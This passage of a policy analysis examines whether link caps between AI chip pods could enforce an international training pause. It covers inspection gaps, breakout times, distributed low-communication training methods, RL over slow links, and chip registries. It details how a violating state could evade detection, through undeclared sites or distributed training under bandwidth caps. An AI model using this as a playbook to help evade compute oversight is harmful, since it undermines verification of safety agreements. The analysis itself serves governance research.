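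Scattering the chips among many small sites may not lengthen recovery, because crews can collect them while others repair power and cooling. If the transformers took eight months, one or two months of collection would not affect the total. Scattering would matter more if some chips were in countries that refused to send them back.

Scattered chips are also harder to inspect. If each of the 1,400 racks were in a different building, inspectors would have to watch 1,400 places instead of one. Scher and colleagues want to consolidate chips, and would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A reasonable compromise might be a few dozen monitored sites, each too small for a large run, with fast links between them prohibited.

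### How would inspectors check?

Inspectors would first need a complete list of what each site contained. They could compare serial numbers with purchase records, watch crews remove the equipment, and follow it to storage or destruction. They would then have to make sure nobody put the network back.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Reinstalled switches, new cables and missing chips | Work between visits, and cables under floors or inside walls |
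| Cameras | Crews working at any hour | Areas out of view, faked footage, and fast cables that look slow |
| Seals on ports, cabinets and crates | Signs that someone has opened them | Who did it and when, and equipment without seals |
| Satellite images | New substations, chillers and turbines | Anything indoors, including the whole network |
| Records of network sales | Large orders for switches and transceivers | Old stock, parts taken from telecom companies, and undeclared factories |

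Scher and Thiergart suggest supplementing inspections and cameras with monitoring of the network supply chain, to help ensure that an approved slow cable has not been altered to carry data faster. They expect the basic checks to be straightforward but think hidden communication devices would be harder to rule out.

A full rebuild at a declared site would be very hard to hide, since hundreds of technicians would have to work there for weeks. A government that attempted one would probably expel the inspectors and cover the cameras on the first day. Other countries would then know almost immediately and have nearly the full breakout time to respond. A violator could still shorten that warning by secretly collecting parts and laying cable beforehand.

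A government that wanted secrecy would more likely build at an undeclared site, with no cameras or seals. Sales records would be weak evidence of such a site, because one cluster's transceivers are less than 1 percent of a year's world production, and a makeshift Ethernet network might need only about 75 switches. Satellites might spot new cooling equipment, but the site could be inside an ordinary factory or data center that already had cooling.

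Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centers. The chips come from few suppliers, and a cluster needs thousands of them. Even good tracking would leave some gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used for violations.

People and records inside AI companies could help fill these gaps. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending auditors into the companies, most of which already log their computing jobs and experiments. Many also record employees' screens and keystrokes. A secret project could keep its work out of those logs, but it would still need skilled engineers, and someone might notice where they had gone. Scher and Thiergart also think interviews and protected channels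 for whistleblowers would probably be effective.

### What if one country recovers faster?

The United States and China would probably need similar amounts of time to restore one or two clusters, but they would regain different amounts of computing power. In May 2025 the United States had nearly three quarters of all advanced AI clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

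A training run that took three months at Colossus 2 would take more than three and a half years at a site with 7 percent of its capacity. So even if both governments rebuilt in two months, the American breakout time would be much shorter, unless China combined many sites or found a way to train with less compute. China's strength in transceivers, transformers and batteries would matter more if both countries were trying to restore dozens of clusters and China had enough chips to fill them.

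The American advantage may not last. The Carnegie Endowment reports that US projects move faster than those in most other countries, but that limited grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition are becoming more serious obstacles. Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that investors care more about how quickly a country can connect new data centers to power than about energy prices or tax breaks. Fast connections would also help a government that had to replace power equipment after leaving an agreement.

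Differences in how countries store or destroy their equipment could matter just as much. Suppose Gan's rival kept its network parts at home and could recover in two months, while the leader had destroyed its own and needed eight. At the start of the pause, this six-month difference would cut the leader's time to detect cheating from 12 months to six. After two years, when the rival could catch up in 5.7 months, the leader would fall behind even if it discovered the violation on the first day.

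In that situation, the country that could rebuild faster could gain if the agreement collapsed. It would gain most if the two countries had similar numbers of chips and even a short lead was valuable, for example because the first to develop a stronger model could use it to speed up further research. It would gain much less if its rival had ten times as much computing power and soon overtook it. The slower country would know this and might break the agreement first to avoid being caught unprepared.

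In an example Forethought gives from Plan A, China would have 20 percent of the world's active computing by 2040 and the United States 35 percent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to its share before the deal. If the deal collapsed and the two sides destroyed each other's data centers, the stored chips would survive, leaving China with about a tenth as much computing as the United States instead of more than half. China would have a strong reason to avoid that outcome, even if the United States had cheated first.

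Negotiators could try to give both countries the same breakout time instead of having them remove the same parts. The country with more chips might have to store more of its equipment abroad or accept smaller pods. But each side would have to reveal how many spare parts it had and how fast its factories could work, which it would rather keep secret. Estimates of breakout time would also be rough, since recovery from a destroyed network could take anywhere from two to eight months. An error that large could easily exceed the difference the negotiators were trying to remove.

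## Could a large run be spread over many small sites?

Developers can already train at least medium-sized models at many sites over ordinary internet connections. In March 2026, one team reported a 72-billion-weight model trained this way. Training it took about a thousandth as much computing as the largest known training run. An enforced speed cap of around 1 Mb/s would still slow such methods severely, but removing the fast cables and leaving ordinary links in place would slow them far less.

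Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at several sites. In decentralized training, many owners contribute chips and no central body runs the project. Both use much the same methods, but a government breaking an agreement would control its own chips and would not need volunteers.

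### Exchanging updates less often

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends only the overall change in its weights. Software averages these changes and applies the result to the shared model, and every group continues from the new version. Groups that exchange once every 500 steps send a five-hundredth as much data as groups that pool gradients after every step.

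The copies drift apart while they train separately, so less frequent exchanges can make the model worse. Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a model with 150 million weights in which exchanging every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary training. In a follow-up with 1.1 billion weights, exchanging every 125 steps worked slightly worse than ordinary training, and exchanging every 500 steps worked worse still.

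Training also becomes less efficient as groups are added. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as an ordinary one.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each exchange is still a burst of data as large as the model, and the chips wait for it. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the groups send a few layers at a time, keep training while the data was in transit, and shrink each number to four bits. The largest model they trained had 4 billion weights and took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

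Douillard and colleagues compared the results by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With 1 billion weights and 30 steps between exchanges, the new method's loss was 2.48, against 2.49 for ordinary training. In a longer run with 100 steps between exchanges, both methods reached 2.45, but the new one sent 11 terabytes between groups instead of 4,418. Most of these experiments used only two groups. For a model with 100 billion weights, they relied on a simulation, which suggested that links of 1 to 5 Gb/s would keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time. Ordinary training would need about 300 Gb/s.

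Other researchers have had trouble with parts of this method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests in which a model with 1.5 billion weights kept training during transfers but was not sent in pieces. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another, so sending the model in pieces may be what keeps the method stable. Training during transfers also saved almost no time on slow links, because the delay can safely cover only about five steps.

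*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google team's method that lets each group train at its own speed instead of keeping pace with the others. At every step, each group exchanges one twenty-fourth of the model with a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits briefly for late groups, then merges what has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. If one group fails, the others keep training.

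The team tested this by simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, using a few thousand real ones. With eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a version of ordinary training that can also drop failed chips. A model with 5 billion weights trained this way averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 69.7 for the ordinary method, and did slightly worse on images (58.6 compared with 59.4). The approach also worked when a single run combined two generations of Google's chips. This matters for an agreement because a government could combine whatever chips its small sites had.

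Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using real long-distance connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In a simulation of eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s. This figure is close to the 0.8 Gb/s of the copper cables that Clymer would install between racks, and 840 times Scher and Thiergart's cap.

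### A 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet

The largest test so far was run outside the big companies. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers who could join or leave at any time. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most using a single server of eight B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

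Each server trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared a compressed update. SparseLoCo, the compression method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 14 bits, two for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The server saves whatever it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small corrections are still sent eventually.

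Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were working about 94.5 percent of the time. Seventy seconds seems too short for the link speeds they assume, 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. With these settings an update is nearly 2 GB, which would take well over two minutes to upload, and downloading everyone else's would take about ten more. Many participants may have had faster connections. But even with a twelve-minute wait, the chips would have been busy more than 60 percent of the time.

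The finished model performs about as well as a good model from 2023. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data, the comparison cannot measure how much the slow links reduced quality, but it is evidence that the method still works at this size. Late in the run, progress stalled until the team reduced the size of the shared updates.

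The table compares the three methods. The compute figure for Decoupled DiLoCo is for its model with 5 billion weights, since Google has not given a figure for the larger model.

| Method | Largest model | Compute | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 4 billion weights | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Loss of 2.48 against 2.49, at 1 billion weights |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion weights | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 69.8% against 70.1% on text tests without failures, at 5 billion weights |
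| SparseLoCo (Covenant-72B), 2026 | 72 billion weights | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% against 65.6% on MMLU, for LLaMA-2-70B |

Covenant-72B also shows that smaller pods would not solve the problem. Most participants had only eight chips, so limiting every pod to a single server would not have affected them.

### How far behind the frontier?

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly a thousand times the computing used for Covenant-72B. Newer models have probably used more, since computing for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, but companies now disclose little about it. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B.

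The gap has been closing. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If decentralized and frontier runs kept growing at their past rates, decentralized runs would catch up about five and a half years after the end of 2025. But recent growth looks slower. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with DiLoCo in late 2024, used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much a little over a year later, which is closer to the growth rate of frontier runs.

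Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they would have difficulty collecting enough chips. It expects existing methods, used together, to support much larger runs despite slow links. In late 2025 the largest active decentralized network had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data center. Epoch AI estimated that these networks could grow another 30-fold to 3,000-fold, based on the size of past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network.

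This forecast offers little reassurance about a government that breaks an agreement, because it could order companies to hand over chips instead of recruiting volunteers. The measure deliberately leaves those chips in working order, and many of them are outside the giant sites. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centers in late 2025 each held less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

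Training spread over many small sites would become a problem much sooner for a treaty with a low limit. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B was trained with nearly half that much compute, using about 160 chips at a time.

### Joining large sites with private fibre

Companies that own a few very large sites do not need low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be beside an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would connect the sites.

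The sites would exchange full gradients after every step, as in a single cluster. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion weights and about five seconds of computing per step, and allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so bandwidth is a harder problem than distance. Each link would have to carry 6 million Gb/s, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

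Epoch AI estimates that connecting the sites would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. This would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips, and exchanging data between them would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Companies have already spread training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 km apart.

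Breaking up a large campus would achieve little if private fibre could rejoin the pieces. With enough fibre, chips moved from a one-gigawatt site to 50 sites of 20 megawatts could train a model together almost as well as before. A limit at the edge of each pod would prevent this wherever the pods were. If the agreement limited only the size of sites, inspectors would also have to check every fibre leaving them.

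### Ordinary links compared with an enforced cap

How much these methods weaken the measure depends on the speed of the remaining network links. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full update at 32 bits per weight is 400 GB. Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression, which is measured relative to 32-bit numbers, would reduce that to about 2.7 GB. Sending 2.7 GB takes under four minutes at 100 Mb/s, a common speed for home internet, and about six hours at 1 Mb/s.

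The next table gives the time to send one compressed update in one direction. The fastest link is Clymer's replacement copper cable.

| Model size | Compressed update | At 800 Mb/s | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion weights | 2.7 GB | 27 seconds | 3.6 minutes | 6 hours |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 11 GB | 1.8 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 18 GB | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 41 hours |

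Each group also needs the other groups' changes. In the Covenant-72B run, participants downloaded every update that the organisers had accepted. With 20 participants and 100 billion weights, each participant would download about 52 GB a round, which takes over an hour at 100 Mb/s and nearly five days at 1 Mb/s. A central server could average the updates and send back one result, as in Decoupled DiLoCo. To keep the download as small as the upload, the server would have to compress the average as much as participants compress their updates, which the Covenant-72B team did not try.

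Suppose this worked, and a developer used it to repeat Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 128 pods. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so 30 steps take about three minutes. With one 800 Mb/s cable per pod, the update would arrive in less time than that, and the chips could keep training while it travelled. At 100 Mb/s, the run would take about five times as long as on a full-speed network, and at 1 Mb/s, nearly 500 times as long.

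The developer could have the pods exchange data less often. With 500 steps between exchanges, as in the 2023 experiments, the pods would train for 52 minutes before each exchange. A speed of 100 Mb/s would then be fast enough, but the 1 Mb/s cap would slow the run by a factor of about 29, so a run of a little over two months would take more than five years. Nobody has shown that so few exchanges and such heavy compression work together in a large model.

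By Epoch AI's rule, using 128 copies would also require about 2.6 times as much computing, which brings the total slowdown under the cap to about 75 times. The real penalty may be lower, because the rule comes from small models and the Google team found that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Still, a 75-fold slowdown is not far from the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. A developer with 800 Mb/s cables would face almost no penalty beyond the extra computing.

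Epoch AI similarly calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over a 60 Mb/s connection would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data. Covenant-72B's 30 steps and 146-fold compression would cut the transfer time to a little over a year. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, the same transfers would take about 70 years.

Removing the fast cables would therefore be a weak measure by itself. It would stop ordinary training, but a capable developer could switch to methods that use slow links, perhaps after some months of trial and error. An enforced cap is much harder to get around because it also covers the slow links.

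### How much room is left for a cap?

Scher and Thiergart anticipated much of this in 2024. They assumed that a developer could exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress each one a hundredfold. They based the compression figure on CocktailSGD, a method that had shrunk updates 117-fold, though only when adjusting models that were already trained. With both savings, each pod training Llama would exchange 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They estimated that inference, or answering users, takes 0.085 MB/s. Training would therefore need about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, down from about 1.5 million times.

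They called this step rough and "a large source of error", but still found bandwidth limits "especially promising" as a way to tell training from inference.

Covenant-72B is a better guide to what a developer can do. Its compression is 146-fold relative to 32-bit numbers, but 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. With 30 steps between exchanges, the total reduction in traffic is about 2,200-fold, well short of the 10,000-fold they assumed. The table also includes an untested combination of 500 steps between exchanges with the same compression. The last column uses LMSYS's measurements of DeepSeek on 128 H100s, which put the traffic from users at about 1.8 MB/s.

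| Assumed method | Traffic for each training pod | Multiple of 0.085 MB/s | Multiple of 1.8 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's settings | 60 MB/s | 700 | 34 |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 13.1 MB/s | 150 | 7 |
| 500 steps with Covenant-72B's compression | 3.6 MB/s | 42 | 2 |

The gap is comfortably wide in every row with the original inference estimate, but it almost disappears in the last row with the newer one. This makes it much more important to compress the text or set a tighter limit on outgoing data.

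Splitting one copy of a model among pods has become easier too. Epoch AI reports that the startup Pluralis Research has compressed the traffic between layers by up to a hundredfold and has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way. Scher and Thiergart had supposed that a cheater might use such compression.

Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on links, because new methods can cut the exchanges between groups up to 500-fold. They conclude that some kinds of interconnect may now matter much less. They also worry that developers could split one run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies, each too small to report. This would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information about their customers.

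These doubts apply mainly to ordinary internet speeds, which are at least a hundred times Scher and Thiergart's cap, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Kryś and colleagues also stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce how much a training run needs. They expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

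*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 feasibility study, names distributed training as one of the main threats to controls on computing. One alternative to a cap would be software that recognises training from a data center's power use and network traffic. Such software has reached 95 percent accuracy with operators who were not trying to fool it, but it becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Counters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common.

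The rival methods also have problems, and most are further from use than a bandwidth limiter. The study's pessimism supports combining a bandwidth cap with other checks more strongly than it supports dropping the cap.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

A cap works only at sites that inspectors know about. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that distributed training could exceed the compute limits in every existing or proposed rule, even on hardware too small to require monitoring. The simulation extrapolates far beyond experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, so its results for the largest runs are much less certain than its general finding.

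Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's report and the 2025 treaty proposal. Rahman does not think bandwidth caps would do much about undeclared sites, and recommends tracking the chips themselves.

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, every sale or move, and when the chip goes out of use. It would work particularly well against distributed training, which wastes computing power and so needs more chips than a single cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that governments would locate and start tracking most existing chips on the day an agreement began, which would leave few for a secret project. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may also have to monitor fairly small sites, because distributed training can make many sites act as one.

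Future chips could help by proving where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips need better protection against that. The check would also require new chips, or an extra processor attached to the old ones.

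The 2025 treaty proposal limited unmonitored groups of chips to the computing power of 16 H100s, but it did not limit their memory, which affects how large a model a site can train. MIRI now also wants registration for any group with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount attached to 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The rule would change little for declared pods, because a single 72-chip rack has more than ten times that much memory and would have to be registered anyway.

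More sites also mean more people who could report the run. MIRI estimates that a secret frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of separate sites, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it. The proposed treaty offers rewards and protection to people who report such work. A longer run would also give people more chances to come forward.

Under the same treaty, the United States and China could inspect places at random or on suspicion. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the other sites. MIRI concludes that such a project would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

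That confidence seems reasonable for a company hiding from its own government, but less so for a government acting on its own territory, which could threaten potential whistleblowers and turn inspectors away. A refusal would at least alert the other countries, but they still would not know how far the project had got. Rewards would also be worth much less to a whistleblower who could not safely leave the country.

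Tracking chips through the registry would be hardest if an agreement moved them out of the largest sites. Dispersing a one-gigawatt site would mean shipping about 460,000 B200s to as many as 200 new addresses. If 1 percent went missing on the way, that would be 4,600 chips, nearly 30 times as many as the Covenant-72B run used at once.

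## What AI progress would continue without large training runs?

Limits on network links could keep developers from building much larger base models, but they could still improve the models they have. Reinforcement learning sends far less data between pods than pre-training does, and research on better methods needs hardly any fast links. One pod can also train a fairly capable model in a year. An agreement meant to halt AI progress would therefore also have to limit total computing, check what the chips are running and restrict some research.

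### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning (RL) alternates between having a model attempt tasks and updating its weights. In each round of the run that *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes, a model with 32 billion weights wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. The developers then used those 4,096 answers to update the weights eight times.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning goes into the attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements in which attempts took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long answers, over 90 percent of each step's time. In *PEARL* (2026), which trained a small model to fix software bugs, attempts took 81.8 percent of the time, even though they ran on four times as many chips as the updates. *INTELLECT-2* used 4.5 times as many computing operations for attempts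 as for updates.

Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that does it on chips that also serve users. The attempts return to the training site mostly as text. Sending the updated weights to every copy of the model takes more bandwidth.

These updates can be very small. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured models with up to 7 billion weights and found that about 99 percent of the weights were unchanged after each update in the 16-bit format used to run the models. RL changes weights only slightly, and this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. (The training software keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to appear in the 16-bit version.) Developers therefore need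 to send only the weights that changed in the 16-bit version. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained 7-billion-weight models over the public internet, updates averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the receiving machines reconstructed exactly the same weights.

Other teams report similar savings. In *AReaL-DTE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced updates for a 30-billion-weight model from 44.5 GB to under 3 GB. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports up to about 100 times less traffic with identical training results.

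The largest example is commercial. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, trained a model with 1.04 trillion weights. Clusters in the United States and Europe made the attempts and fetched updates from ordinary cloud storage, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Each update was "a handful of gigabytes", counted as 5 GB in the table.

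| What the operator sends | Size | At 800 Mb/s | At 14 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update, 7 billion weights | 108 MB | 1 second | 1 minute | 14 minutes |
| Update, 1.04 trillion weights | 5 GB | 50 seconds | 48 minutes | 11 hours |
| Full copy, 1.04 trillion weights | 2.1 TB | 6 hours | 14 days | 6 months |

Replacing fast cables with ordinary ones at 800 Mb/s would barely slow this kind of training, but a cap of 1 Mb/s would slow it much more, at least for the largest models. *INTELLECT-2* gathered enough attempts for a new round in 22 to 29 minutes, so waiting 11 hours for each update would make rounds more than 20 times as long. The slowdown might be smaller, because attempts generated with slightly outdated weights are still useful. In tests on a much smaller model, using weights up to four steps old did no harm.

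In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer judges that restricting links alone might do little to slow RL.

Link limits still restrict how large such a run can get, because the chips that compute the updates have to work closely together. If those chips all had to fit in one pod, and attempts took 4.5 times as much computing as updates, the whole run could use only about 5.5 times the computing that pod can do. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a way for four separate groups of chips to share the updating with much less traffic, but only for models with up to 7 billion weights.

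### How far can RL take an existing model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) now accounts for much more of AI progress than it did when researchers first proposed limits on network links. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made most of their progress from 2018 to 2023 by scaling up pre-training, and have since shifted toward adding large amounts of RL to pre-trained models. Kourabi and Patel (2026) also attribute major recent gains to RL. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training.

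Leading companies rarely publish the exact share of training compute that goes to RL. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, Cursor's next model, went into Cursor's own training. That training included some further pre-training on code, so RL's share was below 85 percent. The other 15 percent presumably went into Kimi K2.5, the open Chinese model that Cursor started from.

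On Cursor's own programming test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of programming tests, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Cursor had nearly caught up with the leading models of spring 2026 in programming without pre-training a model from scratch.

But RL depends on what the base model can already do. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one fine-tuned version of a small model produced the target text 42.8 percent of the time before RL. The original model and a differently tuned version never produced it, so RL had no successes to reinforce and their rates stayed at zero.

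*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and RL. For a tiny model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. When the base model was weak, extra pre-training helped more than extra RL.

In an experiment with a smaller model, Cursor also found that more pre-training on code led to better RL results. In its main run, though, RL improved both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts, which suggests that the model was learning to solve new problems and not just producing known solutions more reliably. Still, Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing. A block on pre-training would stop projects like that one, and developers would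 probably see smaller gains from RL as their base models aged.

### What one pod can train in a year

A pod can also train a model from scratch without sending anything outside. An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, 128 chips can do this much in a year:

128 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a related draft titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft sets the same ceiling and also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

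The table compares the pod with a rack of 72 GB200 chips, each of which Nvidia rates at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same precision.

| Amount of training | FLOP | 128 H100s | 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft limit on further training | 10²³ | 23 days | 16 days |
| Draft limit on any training run | 10²⁴ | 7.5 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
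| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 12.5 years | 9 years |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 310 years | 220 years |

One pod therefore could not reach the frontier by itself, but it could exceed either limit within a year. Forty percent is a fairly high utilization rate; Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and 5 to 20 percent for RL when it estimates other companies' computing. At those rates, the H100 pod would do 0.6 to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training in a year, or 0.2 to 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL.

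A large site with 100,000 GB200s would also have nearly 1,400 racks, each of which could train a different model. Those models would not add up to one frontier model, but they could be useful as specialists or experiments.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation

LoRA, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test, adapts a model without changing its original weights. Developers train two thin grids of numbers beside each large grid of weights. If the large grid is 16,384 by 16,384 and the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, they train about 524,000 numbers instead of 268 million, or 0.2 percent as many. LoRA works well for teaching a model a specialty or a style, and generally less well for adding broad new knowledge. Much of this work fits in a single pod, so a limit on links between pods would barely affect it.

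Models can also produce training material for other models. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In some of these tasks, an AI agent deleted a feature from a working program, and Composer had to write it again and pass the original tests. Making such tasks is ordinary inference, and the results are mostly text and code, which are easy to send over slow links.

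Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It can produce a small model that is inexpensive to run and keeps much of the larger model's ability. A pod could still do this with a small model under link limits. But distillation mostly spreads existing abilities, so it would do more to help weaker developers catch up than to advance the frontier.

Models can also improve without any training if they spend longer on each problem. Epoch AI agrees that this is often a more efficient use of computing than more RL, at least for problems the model can already solve sometimes. But RL can enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking. Longer thinking uses more chip time, but the measure is designed not to restrict inference.

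### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Better algorithms would steadily increase what the remaining computers could do. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after one year a pod's 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 needed. After a little over five years, the same amount of computation would match Grok 4's training run.

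That projection probably overstates future progress. Researchers found past improvements while computing power was growing quickly, and they could test promising ideas in large runs. Some methods may help only large models, and others that look good in a small test may fail at full size. Without large runs, developers would have trouble telling which methods were worth keeping.

Small experiments would continue. Scher and colleagues propose letting anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without approval or monitoring. A GB200 rack could finish an experiment of that size in about 39 hours, so a site with 100,000 chips could run more than 800 of them a day.

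Clymer suggests that developers could use each rack to train a model about the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, every few hours. Repeating GPT-3's original training, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take a GB200 rack seven weeks. But if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, six years of progress would reduce that to less than two hours. The suggestion is therefore reasonable for a model that uses modern methods and only has to match GPT-3's abilities.

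AI agents could design many of these experiments, write the code and analyze the results, all through inference. The same site could run roughly two million agent sessions at once, based on the earlier estimate of about 1,500 per rack, and link limits would hardly affect them. But the experiments would also need chips, leaving fewer to run the agents. That shortage might limit the agents' progress more than slow links would.

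The next table summarizes the measure's likely effects. The first column of effects is for ordinary 800 Mb/s cables between pods, and the second is for an enforced cap of 1 Mb/s.

| Source of progress | Ordinary cables | 1 Mb/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base models | Slowed a little, if developers switch to low-communication methods | Slowed enormously |
| RL on the largest models | Hardly slowed | Slowed perhaps twentyfold |
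| RL on small models | Untouched | Hardly slowed, since it fits in a pod |
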